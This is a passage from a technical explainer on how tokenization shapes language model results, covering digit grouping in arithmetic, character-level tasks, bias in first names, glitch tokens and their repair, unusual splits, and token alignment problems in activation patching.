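These results come from 2023 models, and the effect was weaker in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. When GPT-3.5 first repeated the problem with commas and then solved it, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. A current model that reasons before answering could regroup the digits in the same way. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes frontier models as depending on excessive amounts of reasoning for arithmetic, so a good score today may require many tokens.

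### Training with different number tokenizers

Changing a question's format shows how well an existing model handles an unfamiliar split, but researchers have to train models with each split to find out which is easiest to learn. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* compares five models with about 1.45 billion parameters each, trained on the same mixture of text. The table shows their average accuracy, in percent, on simple arithmetic problems that include decimals and all four operations.

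| Digits | Byte-pair encoding | Threes from the left | Threes from the right | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 | 75 | 76 |
| 2 | 37 | 43 | 46 | 44 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 26 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 |

(The fifth model, which combined byte-pair encoding with grouping from the right, did not gain consistently from the grouping.)

The comparison between grouping digits from the left and from the right is the cleanest, because those models share a vocabulary and differ only in where they split long numbers. Grouping from the right helped with most operations, but not with multiplication. Single digits had a larger advantage, but it is harder to interpret because that model used another company's tokenizer, which also splits ordinary words differently, and because the models with larger vocabularies had fewer layers to keep the total parameter count equal.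 The differences between tokenizers were smaller on word problems.

Misalignment can't easily explain the results for three-digit numbers. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes keeps a three-digit integer as one token, so misalignment can arise only if the answer is longer or has decimals. Yet the model with single-digit tokens scored 26%, against 7% and 11% for the other models. If the difference really comes from how the tokenizers split numbers, something else must make tokens that hold a whole number harder to learn.

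### Is the difficulty in the question or the answer?

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* argues that the answer's tokens are the main cause. During training, a model gets feedback on one token at a time. Suppose the correct sum is 578 and the model favours 579. If each number is a single token, the model gets no credit for the first two digits. If each digit is a token, the model makes three choices among ten options and gets separate feedback on each. Random guessing would succeed once in a thousand attempts either way, but a model that writes single digits can learn them one at a time.

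An ordinary model uses the same tokenizer for the question and the answer, so its scores can't separate the effects of tokenizing each one. The experiment therefore used small models trained from scratch, with four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. The models added two numbers with a sum of at most 999. The question and the answer each used either single-digit or whole-number tokens, which gave four conditions. All the models had the same vocabulary of 1,003 tokens and received feedback only on the answer. Each condition covered 18 combinations of training settings, with ten random starting points for each combination, for a total of 720 models.

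In one experiment, numbers were written backwards, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The model then produced the units first, as people do on paper, so it never needed a carry from a digit it hadn't written yet.

The table gives the share of 500 test problems that the models answered exactly right, averaged over the five best saved versions in each condition.

| Numbers in the question | Answer | Exactly right |
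|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 1.000 |
| Single digits | One token | 0.989 |
| One token each | Single digits | 0.986 |
| One token each | One token | 0.853 |

Only the models that used whole-number tokens on both sides scored low. Changing either side to single digits removed most of the errors, and the two mixed conditions scored almost the same. The answer's tokens therefore can't be all that matters, because then the two conditions with single-digit answers would have matched each other, as would the two with one-token answers.

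The training curves support the argument better than the table does. When all four models were trained with the same settings, the two with answers split into single digits learned similarly, as did the two with one-token answers. Learning was fast and reliable when both question and answer were split into single digits, and much less reliable when both used whole-number tokens. The table compares the best versions from different settings and points in training, so it shows what each kind of model can achieve with enough attempts, not how easily it learns. Together, the results suggest that one-token answers make addition harder to learn, though the question's tokens may also have an effect.

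The probes described earlier separated the conditions more clearly. The answer's format determined which digits they could decode at the equals sign, just before the answer, regardless of how the question was split. In models that wrote single digits, the probes' accuracy on later digits stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, so these models had apparently computed only the next digit.

The result changed when the numbers were in the normal order. The first digit of the answer can then depend on a carry from digits the model has not yet written. The table shows how accurately a linear probe could read those later digits from the last layer of models that write one digit at a time.

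| Numbers in the question | Digit | Reversed order | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Second | 11% | 29% |
| Single digits | Third | 10% | 13% |
| One token each | Second | 12% | 69% |
| One token each | Third | 18% | 56% |

A model that writes one digit at a time can therefore represent later digits when the task requires it. The table also shows a large difference between models whose answers have the same format, which the answer's tokens alone can't explain. How the question was split seems to have affected what the models represented, though the researchers emphasise the answer.

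Singh and Strouse had also found that the question's tokens matter. In one test, they gave GPT-3.5 a problem with digits grouped from the left, along with worked examples that grouped only the answers from the right. This helped less than having the model repeat the whole problem with commas. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because one is about how hard a task is to learn and the other is about how a trained model handles groups that don't line up. Nobody has yet settled the matter by varying the question and answer groupings separately when training a large model, which would be expensive.

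A tokenizer can also prevent a model from learning number structure that the same network would learn with a different tokenizer. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment on adding six-digit numbers. When the tokenizer split the numbers into groups of three digits, probes could read from the model's number representations whether a number was even and its remainder after division by 5 or 10. When most six-digit numbers were single tokens, the probes found none of this. One likely reason is that there are 900,000 six-digit numbers, so each token appears rarely in training. A researcher who tested only the second model might wrongly attribute the failure to the network instead of the tokenizer.

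### What this means for comparisons of mathematical ability

Llama 3 represents 578 as one token and Qwen represents it as three, so comparing them on arithmetic also compares two ways of tokenizing numbers. In the survey mentioned earlier, of papers from four language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, 83 of the 120 papers (69%) compared models that tokenize numbers differently without saying so. Of the other 37 papers, 11 reported how the models tokenize numbers, 20 tested only one kind of model, and six included a model whose tokenizer the researchers couldn't identify.

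According to the survey, the effect could be negligible in some of the 83 papers and decisive in others, so it doesn't show that their conclusions are wrong. The survey's own evidence comes from very small models that answer immediately, while many of the models in the surveyed papers could write out intermediate steps. A gap on difficult word problems is also less likely to depend on three-digit addition than a gap on plain sums.

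Some arithmetic failures occur with every tokenizer. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that all the models it tested, whatever their size and tokenization, had trouble adding several numbers at once. The models relied on a rule of thumb that uses only the next digit to predict a carry, so they can get the sum wrong when the carry depends on digits further along. Switching to single-digit tokens doesn't fix this, because the model still writes the leftmost digits first.

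Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured the distances between six models' internal activations for the numbers 4 to 20. The distances mostly followed the ratio between the numbers, but there was an extra gap between numbers below 10 and numbers from 10 up. Token count can't explain this gap in the two Llama 3 models, which use one token for each of these numbers. It could contribute in the other four models, which use one more token for a two-digit number than for a one-digit number.

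Cacioli concludes that a change in token count makes the gap larger but isn't necessary for it. The evidence that it makes the gap larger is mixed. Cacioli measured the gap by how much a formula's correlation with the distances improved when the formula included a fixed jump at the boundary. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 uses one token on both sides of 10 and on both sides of 100. At 10, its improvement was the smallest, at 0.023, which fits the conclusion. At 100, its improvement was 0.319, the second largest among the five instruction-tuned models. At 150, where no digit is added, it was only 0.017. Numbers on either side of 10 or 100 also differ in written length and in how people use them, and the study doesn't separate those explanations.

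### Letters inside tokens

To count the Rs in "strawberry", a model first has to recover each token's spelling, which it can only have learned from text, such as passages that spell words out. It then has to keep track of the letters across tokens and add up the Rs. Any of these steps could cause a wrong count, but only the first is specific to tokenization.

*SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested nine models on practical tasks that depend on single characters. In one task, the model reads a Gomoku board written in text characters. Gomoku is a game in which players try to place five stones in a row. The tokenizer may put several squares into one token, so the model can't locate a stone by counting tokens. The benchmark has ten such tasks, and the main evaluation used 1,700 questions. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on five measures.

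| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct a text from keystrokes | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30 | 43 | 25 | 40 |
| Mask private numbers | 54 | 96 | 59 | 98 |
| Find diagonal lines in Gomoku | 30 | 81 | 34 | 94 |
| Read a map from the game Sokoban | 79 | 99 | 48 | 98 |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 reason before they answer, and R1's reasoning often spells out tokens character by character. This takes a lot of text: R1 used an average of 2,102 tokens per question on the keystroke tasks, compared with 21 for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o4-mini found 97% of the diagonal lines at its high reasoning setting and 42% at the low one. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, dates from August 2025, so the scores don't describe the best models of late 2026.

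Reasoning did not help every model. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to reason read 18% of the maps from another game correctly, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size read 33%. On a task with DNA and protein sequences, the small reasoning model did best with about 2,048 tokens of reasoning and got worse when Hou and colleagues made it reason for longer.

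*Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* argues that tokenization fundamentally limits how well step-by-step reasoning can work. Large models still seem able to do a lot within that limit. DeepSeek-R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3 and uses the same tokenizer, yet it reconstructed 94% of the texts, while V3 reconstructed none. A poor score without reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the model can't work out the letters.

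Hou and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. The probes predicted how often each character occurred in a string, using only the activation at the string's last token. They did much better than chance after two or three layers, and better on normal words than on strings of random letters. The model thus has some information about spelling, even if it doesn't always use it well.

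The benchmark can't show how many of the errors come from the tokenizer, because it doesn't compare the same model or the same task under different tokenizations. Reconstructing a text from keystrokes, for example, means applying a series of deletions in order, which could be hard to do in one step even for a model that reads single characters. Hou and colleagues note that models without a fixed tokenizer still struggle with character-level tasks.

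### Word length or token count?

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, came closer to separating the explanations. They tested models on 58 puzzles from the *New York Times* game Spelling Bee, in which the player gets seven letters and has to find words of at least four letters that use only those seven and include one required letter. The 39 configurations tested covered five Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, with various reasoning settings.

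The apparent effect of tokenization in these results may come from word length, because longer words usually have more tokens. On average, the configurations found 25.0% of the words that Qwen's tokenizer keeps whole, 17.9% of those it splits in two and 7.2% of those it splits in three. But they also found 27.5% of the four-letter words and only 3.0% of the words with ten or more letters.

Tuck and Verma used partial correlations to separate the effect of a word's letter count from that of its token count. A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related after accounting for a third. Here, zero means that one count doesn't help predict which of the 2,007 target words the models find once the other is accounted for, and a negative value means that words with more letters or tokens are harder to find.

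| | Number of letters, adjusted for tokens | Number of tokens, adjusted for letters |
|---|---|---|
| All 39 configurations | −0.446 | −0.110 |
| 30 Qwen3 configurations | −0.399 | −0.004 |

The second row is the better test because the token counts come from Qwen's own tokenizer, and the other models split some of the words differently. For Qwen, token count adds nothing once length is known.

The researchers also compared words of equal length. At each length from four to seven letters, the success rate for finding one-token words was only one to five percentage points higher than for two-token words. The relation between token count and success was statistically significant for five- and six-letter words but not for four- or seven-letter words. Familiarity could also explain such a small advantage, since common words are more likely to be single tokens and the researchers didn't match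 the words by frequency.

Tuck and Verma say that this rules out the tokenizer as a confound when comparing Qwen models of different sizes. A shared tokenizer can't by itself explain why one of these models beats another, and the analysis shows that token count doesn't explain why long words are harder. But tokenization could still affect spelling. A seven-letter word that is a single token shows the model no boundaries between its letters, while splitting it into three tokens reveals a little more of its spelling. If the missing boundaries made single-token words harder and their familiarity made them easier, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

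Results also depend on the task. Spelling Bee players have to think of words rather than count letters, and none of the 39 configurations ever used a forbidden letter. The models mostly failed by missing valid words, including short and common ones. They missed "data" in 94% of cases, although 91% of human players found it. The paper suggests that models overlook words with unusual letter patterns, but it doesn't test this directly.

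The evidence for a tokenizer effect is stronger for letter counting. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct counted better when Zheng and colleagues gave it the same words as single characters. This test holds length, frequency and spelling all fixed, which no comparison between different words can do.

### First names and social bias

Researchers often test for social bias by changing the name in a question and checking whether the model's answer changes. Names associated with different groups also tend to differ in token count. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) examined 5,748 first names from US voter records and found that BERT's tokenizer was more likely to keep White names as single tokens than Black, Hispanic or Asian ones, and men's names than women's. If a model treats "Nancy" and "Nichelle" differently, the cause could therefore be the names' associations, their tokenization, or both.

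To separate these, the researchers sorted names by four racial or ethnic categories, two genders and three token counts. They took 30 names for each of the 24 combinations, except for two that had fewer suitable names, for a total of 686. They could then compare, for example, one-token names of Black and White women, or one-token and three-token names of Black women.

The questions came from Social IQa, a multiple-choice test about everyday social situations, where the name in a question should not affect the correct answer. For each name, the researchers gave BERT a very large number of questions with different wrong answers and recorded how often it chose wrong answers containing each of 736 words. With "Nichelle" in the question, for instance, BERT chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent", or about 3.4%. The 736 rates formed a profile for each name.

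They then checked whether they could predict a name's group from its profile. For any two groups, they averaged three randomly chosen profiles from each and assigned every name to the group whose average was closer to the name's profile. If the model treated the groups alike, about half of these assignments would be correct. In most comparisons, nearly 100% were.

The profiles completely separated Black and White women's names even when all of them were single tokens, so token count can't explain the whole racial difference. The profiles also differed by token count among names of the same race and gender. The method did not separate every pair of groups, such as single-token names of Asian men and Asian women. Results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 followed the same general pattern but were weaker.

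The effect of token count is less certain than the effect of race and gender, because An and Rudinger didn't match the names by frequency. One-token names were more common in the models' training text than names of several tokens, so a model may treat "Nancy" differently because the name is common rather than because it is one token. Names of two and three tokens had similar frequencies, so comparing those is less open to this objection. They may still differ in length, which the study didn't control either.

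The method also shows only that the model treats two groups differently, not which group it treats worse. Even small differences, if consistent, can make two sets of profiles perfectly separable.

An and Rudinger tried to remove the differences by training BERT on Social IQa again with names spread evenly across groups and token counts. The differences barely changed, which suggests that BERT had acquired them earlier, during its general training. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 all date from 2018 or 2019, and the tested versions answered only 60% to 71% of the Social IQa questions correctly. The study is a good example of how to separate the effects of group and token count, but its results are weak evidence about current models, which have larger vocabularies and were trained on far more text.

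Even if tokenization had explained the entire difference between groups, the model would still have treated people differently according to their names. An and Rudinger make this point, noting that a technical cause may suggest a technical remedy but doesn't make the treatment fair. A developer trying to fix the problem needs to compare groups at equal token counts, but someone deciding whether to use the model to sort job applications needs the unadjusted comparison, because real applicants' names vary in token count.

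## What do glitch tokens and unusual splits do to a test?

A glitch token is a token that the model never properly learned, and it can appear even when the tokenizer splits a word correctly. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often on different text. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's text gets its own token, but if it rarely occurs in the model's training text, the model has little chance to learn what the token stands for.

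The first well-known glitch token was "_SolidGoldMagikarp", an entry in GPT-2's vocabulary. Users of the forum LessWrong discovered that it set off strange replies (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024, *GlitchProber*). Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, confirmed the token as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, two later models that reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself. This is likely because the later models' training text was less similar to the text used to build the tokenizer.

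Some glitch tokens are leftovers from merging, like "es" in the toy vocabulary. One is GPT-2's "_TheNitrome", a fragment of the username "_TheNitromeFan". A single document can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several long entries in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a code model, to one file that repeats placeholder Latin text to show how long a Java variable name can be.

### Finding glitch tokens

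Land and Bartolo's method has three steps:

1. Set aside the tokens that a prompt can't test. These are fragments of a single character, and "unreachable" tokens, which the tokenizer never produces from text.
2. Rank the other tokens by how untrained their vectors look.
3. Ask the model to repeat the top 2% of the ranking. A token counts as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every one of several prompts.

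The ranking depends on how the model stores its vectors. Some models use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. Training constantly pushes down the probability of tokens that don't come next, so tokens that never come next all drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and compare every other token with that average:

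distance = 1 − cosine similarity(token's vector, average unused vector)

A small distance is suspicious. Most of the tested models have separate vectors for reading tokens, and for these models the measure is the length of the reading vector instead. Weight decay, a common training technique, keeps shrinking all the vectors, and only tokens that occur in the training text receive updates that counteract it. The vectors of unseen tokens therefore end up close to zero.

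They could check the ranking against OLMo, a model with public training data, and it closely followed how often each token had occurred. When they asked OLMo to repeat nearly its whole vocabulary, they confirmed 191 tokens, compared with 175 from the top 2% alone. (Their main table gives 178.)

| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built on the model's own training data | 10 | 0.02% |
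| OLMo v1.7 7B | Reused from GPT-NeoX | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | Reused from GPT-2 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended from GPT-4's | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from GPT-4's | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 7B | Built for Gemma | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | Built for Gemma | 3,161 | 1.23% |

Reusing a tokenizer is associated with more glitch tokens in both pairs at the top of the table. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, but their glitch token counts differ fourfold, so the tokenizer alone doesn't determine the count. The figure for Qwen is probably too low, because 83% of the tokens tested were under-trained and there must be more past the ranking's cutoff.

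*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searches by the model's behaviour instead. It prompts the model to repeat a token and measures the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. It then moves to nearby tokens that are likely to have even higher entropy. In ten models from 2023 and 2024, an average of 980 of the first 2,000 tokens it picked were glitch tokens, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's ranking. The results ranged from 302 for a Mistral model to 1,847 for a Qwen model. These counts measure how well the search works, not what share of a vocabulary is defective.

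### How common are they in current models?

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens were glitch tokens, far more than Land and Bartolo found. Most of this difference probably comes from the broader definition in *GlitchPatch*, which counts a token as a glitch token if the model fails any one of three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it or counting its characters. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced these tasks in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*.

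A model can know a word well and still miscount its letters, so this definition mixes under-trained tokens with the ordinary spelling problems described in the previous section. Counting only the repetition task lowers the share from 17.2% to 9.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 11.9% to 6.8% for Qwen3.8-27B. These lower figures still include any inexact copy, whereas Land and Bartolo required the model to give the token almost no probability.

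The three-task definition of a glitch token is broad. Using it, Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up 2% to 3% of the tokens in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, averaged over seven models. Tokens that common are probably not rare in training data. Their list for one model includes "doesn", the first part of "doesn't".

### Repairing them

Splitting a glitch token's text into tokens that the model handles correctly can fix the problem. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens. This fixed about 40% of them but broke other words, and the total number of glitch tokens went up. For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", which had worked well as a single token.

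The final method leaves the tokenizer unchanged. For each glitch token, it searches in advance for a sequence of normal tokens with the same text, tests the best candidates on the model, and stores the one that works best. When the glitch token appears in a prompt, the software replaces it with the stored sequence. In one example, a model describes "fortawesome" as a game about building forts. After the replacement, it correctly describes a library of icons, although the text of the question is the same.

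The method repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 70.7% for the best earlier method. It reduced glitch tokens from 14.9% to 2.3% of the vocabulary. It can't break a normal token, because it never replaces one. Repair rates from different papers are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues reported 50.1% for their own method, which adjusts the model's internal activations, but it reached only 24.6% in Tang and colleagues' tests on other models.

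### Can a glitch token change a benchmark score?

A glitch token can spoil a test item in several ways. If it is part of a name in the question, the model may answer about something else. Li and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model about the game studio Nitrome and got a sensible answer. When they removed the space after "The", the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome" and the model wrote about curry. If the glitch token is in the correct answer, log-likelihood scoring can mark the item wrong even if the model knows the answer, because the model gives the token almost no probability. In a test of exact copying, the model may be unable to write the required text. These failures affect only models with that token in their vocabulary, so they can also distort comparisons between models.

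Tang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from actual benchmarks. They ran their ten models on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), ARC Challenge, GSM8K and HumanEval, with and without the repair. Only 1.9% of the items contained a glitch token, and the repair applied to 489 cases, counting each model's attempt at an item separately. It changed the outcome in seven, correcting five answers and making two correct ones wrong. No model's score on any benchmark changed by more than one question.

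Even the direction of this effect is uncertain, because seven coin tosses produce five or more heads 23% of the time. These results therefore show no meaningful change in any benchmark score. Some damage could go undetected because the repair doesn't work for every token, but the share of affected items limits how large it can be.

Suppose that 2% of a benchmark's items contain a glitch token. Even if the token decided the outcome of every one of them, the score could be wrong by at most two points. The limit on lost points is tighter still, because items that the model answered correctly have lost nothing:

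maximum loss = share of items with a glitch token × error rate on those items

The table applies this calculation to Tang and colleagues' counts, averaged over the ten models. They report error rates only for items where the repair applied, so the calculation assumes the models got every other item with glitch tokens wrong.

| Benchmark | Items with a glitch token | Maximum loss in points | Answers gained and lost after repair |
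|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.7% | 1.4 | +2, −2 |
| ARC Challenge | 1.4% | 0.5 | +2, 0 |
| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0.3 | +1, 0 |
| HumanEval | 7.6% | 3.3 | 0, 0 |

The true losses are probably much smaller than these upper limits, because models also get these items wrong for reasons unrelated to tokenization. HumanEval has the highest limit because code is full of unusual identifiers and runs of punctuation.

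Evaluators need a separate list of glitch tokens for each model, and the limit is only as reliable as the list. If 2% of the tokens in a test were glitch tokens, as in Li and colleagues' conversations, and they were spread evenly, 64% of 50-token questions would contain at least one, and the limit would be too loose to be useful. For log-likelihood scoring, evaluators also have to check the candidate answers for glitch tokens.

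Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and used them in questions about named things, in sentences to copy, and in function or variable names. The repair raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. Glitch tokens could therefore lower scores much more on a benchmark built around rare strings, such as product codes or software packages, than on MMLU-Pro.

### Ordinary words in unusual pieces

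A model can also receive familiar text in an unfamiliar split, for example when an evaluator tokenizes a prompt and its continuation separately. (Typos change the split too, but they also change the text, so TokSuite's tests of altered text belong in a later section.) Zheng and colleagues ran three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with the same text split in canonical, random and character versions. The random version breaks the canonical tokens into smaller ones at random, and the character version uses only single characters. The table shows the average share of its original score that each model kept.

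| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages make the models look more robust than they are, because a model that only guesses still keeps part of its score on a multiple-choice test. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, OLMo fell from 59.5% to 30.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept about half its score but lost most of its margin above chance. Qwen fell only from 71.7% to 64.4%.

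Unusual splits made some tasks easier. Splitting text into single characters improved Llama's letter counting and raised its accuracy at matching code to a description from 68.6% to 82.9%, and at writing word lists for a given acronym from 49.7% to 57.4%. Grouping digits from the right raised its accuracy on sums and differences of ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%, in line with Singh and Strouse's results for older models. A model's score with the canonical tokenization is therefore not always the best it can achieve.

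Base models do much worse when they have to write a reply. Given a request split into single characters, one wrote "I aam glade tio hear tio hear". Zheng and colleagues found that the base model could still recognize the words. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat a word from an unusual split 90.8% of the time, about as often as the instruction-tuned version. But given a real misspelling and a correctly spelled word in an unusual split, neither version could reliably tell which was misspelled. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the base model treats the text as full of typos and continues in the same style, while the tuned model has learned to reply fluently to whatever it receives.

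Their training experiments support this explanation. A small base model trained on instructions and responses replied fluently as long as a template separated the two. Without the template, the share of real English words in its replies fell from 79% to 7%. An evaluator who forces an unusual split on both a base model and its tuned version may therefore measure this difference in training instead of a difference in knowledge.

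### How models put the words back together

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for rebuilt words inside three instruction-tuned models that were given questions as single characters. It compares the activations at each layer with the vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary, and counts a canonical token as recovered if it is among the five best matches at any position. At the best layer, Gemma 2 9B recovered about 96% of the canonical tokens, Llama 3.2 3B between 56% and 71%, and Qwen 2.5 7B between 51% and 55%.

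To test whether the models use these rebuilt words, the researchers removed the part of each activation pointing towards the recovered token. Accuracy fell sharply when they started the removal in early layers, but barely changed when they started in late ones. They also blocked attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions, among the letters of a single word. When they blocked it within "France" in a question about the country's capital, the probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%, and "Rome" and "Berlin" came next. The model still processed the question as one about a capital, but could no longer reliably identify the country.

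Blocking attention would hurt any method of combining letters, so the removal experiment is better evidence that the models rebuild whole tokens. But recovery doesn't fully explain which models are robust. Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama but lost 2 to 9 points of accuracy, while Llama lost 31 to 36. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more in the early layers and lost less accuracy. Yang and colleagues found no design feature that explains the differences between families.

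### Do "phantom edits" show a tokenizer failure?

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, blame unusual splits for a failure that looks like poor reasoning. They put brackets around 5% of the content words in news articles and told open models to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes returned the original word in different tokens, such as "February" in place of "_February". The researchers call this a phantom edit, and argue that the model treats the new token as a new word and therefore as a successful replacement.

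The brackets may be a simpler explanation. A word directly after a bracket has no space before it, so it usually starts with a different token from the same word in running text. A model that ignored the instruction and copied the word without its brackets would therefore change the token. In one of the models, Gemma 3 4B, 72.2% of the phantom edits replaced a single token with another single token, and Ayoobi and colleagues attribute this largely to pairs that differ only in the leading space. Copying could also explain some of the cases where the number of tokens changed, because a word that is one token after a space may need several after a bracket.

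Zheng and colleagues' results also make the original explanation less likely. Their models nearly always wrote canonical tokens, even when the prompt was split in unusual ways, and recognized most words however they were split. The models had trouble telling unusual splits from misspellings, which shows that they don't treat all versions of a word as identical, but this is a much smaller error than mistaking "February" for a replacement of "_February".

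Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. Phantom edits then fell to between 0% and 5% of attempts, and the models made more real replacements. They take this as evidence that the tokenizer had been hiding the models' ability to do the task. However, blocking those tokens also prevents the model from copying the word, so it has to write something else whether or not tokenization caused the phantom edits. The result shows that the models could produce suitable replacements, but it doesn't explain why they hadn't done so before.

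To separate the explanations, the researchers could give the models the same bracketed articles and ask them to copy the text without the brackets. If the tokens changed in the same way, the change would be a normal part of copying. The researchers could also list the words to replace separately, so that the article needs no brackets. If phantom edits remained common when a plain copy would keep the same token, the case against the tokenizer would be much stronger. The study includes no copying control, and the models chose their tokens partly at random, which could account for some of the rarer splits. The experiment shows that models often fail to replace a marked word, but it doesn't show that the tokenizer causes the failure.

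## How do tokens mislead patching and ablation studies?

To find out which internal activations produce an answer, researchers change some of them while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Ablation removes or weakens activations. In both methods, researchers usually identify an activation by its layer and token position and measure the effect on one target token, so the tokenizer can distort both what they change and what they measure.

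### Patching one pair of prompts

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The method takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, where the right answer is "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

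If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the replaced activation matters for the answer. Researchers repeat the third run for each layer or attention head (a unit within a layer that moves information between positions) and map where the effects are large.

Researchers often measure the effect of a patch with the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". They usually rescale this difference so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means the patch fully restored the original preference.

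The saved activation normally goes into the position with the same number, so the two prompts have to line up token by token. If one prompt names the "Eiffel Tower" and the other the "Colosseum", the words "is" and "in" fall at the same positions only if the tokenizer splits both names into the same number of tokens.

A popular test prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Suppose a researcher replaces "Mary" with "Nichelle", and suppose for illustration that the tokenizer splits "Nichelle" into two tokens. The tokens of the two prompts then no longer line up.

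| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with "Mary" | When | _Mary | _and | _John | _went | _to |
| Prompt with "Nichelle" | When | _Nic | helle | _and | _John | _went |

From the third position on, every saved activation goes to the wrong word. Patching position 4 puts the activation for "_John" where the model is processing "_and". This may well change the output, and the researcher could mistake the disruption for evidence that the position matters to the task.

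Matching the later words by hand solves only part of the problem. "Mary" has one activation per layer and "Nichelle" has two, so the researcher still has to decide which of the two to replace. If "Nichelle" is also the answer, the logit difference uses only its first token, "_Nic", and so has all the faults of first-token scoring.

### Keeping only single tokens

Most researchers avoid the problem by choosing words that fit. Zhang and Nanda's experiments cover five tasks, four of them from earlier circuit and arithmetic studies, and each task restricts its inputs in this way.

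| Task | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | Names of one token |
| Complete the documentation of a Python function | Random English words of one token |
| Complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" | Event names of one token, and years that split into two tokens of two digits |
| Simple arithmetic in GPT-J | Numbers up to 250, or up to 23 for multiplication |
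| Recall a fact | 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts in GPT-2's tokenizer |

Sun (2025) says in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that almost all research on the internal mechanisms of language models uses tasks with one-token answers. This restriction also affects studies that use the logit lens.

These choices make the experiments possible, but they narrow what the results cover. One-token names are mostly common names, and An and Rudinger found that the ones in BERT's vocabulary are more often White and male. When a name is split, the model may have to combine the pieces before it can use the name, as Yang and colleagues observed with words split into single characters. An experiment on one-token names can't show how the model does this. Once it has combined the pieces, the model may use the same attention heads as it does for one-token names, but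 that needs a separate test.

A restriction that suits one tokenizer can also make a task meaningless for a model that uses another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) reports that GPT-2 small gets 100% on the task with the years, while the far larger Llama-3-8B gets 0.0%. Llama 3's tokenizer splits 1745 into "174" and "5", but the prompt ends in "17". The model has presumably never seen "17" followed by another two-digit token, so it writes spaces instead, which is another case of the partial token problem. Haklay and colleagues recognised the cause and left Llama out of that task. Someone who compared only the scores might have concluded that the larger model can't tell which of two years is later.

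### Swapping words or adding noise

Researchers can also patch with a single prompt. Instead of swapping the key word for a similar one, they can disrupt it by adding random noise to its token vectors. This leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so the tokens always line up across runs, however many the word has.

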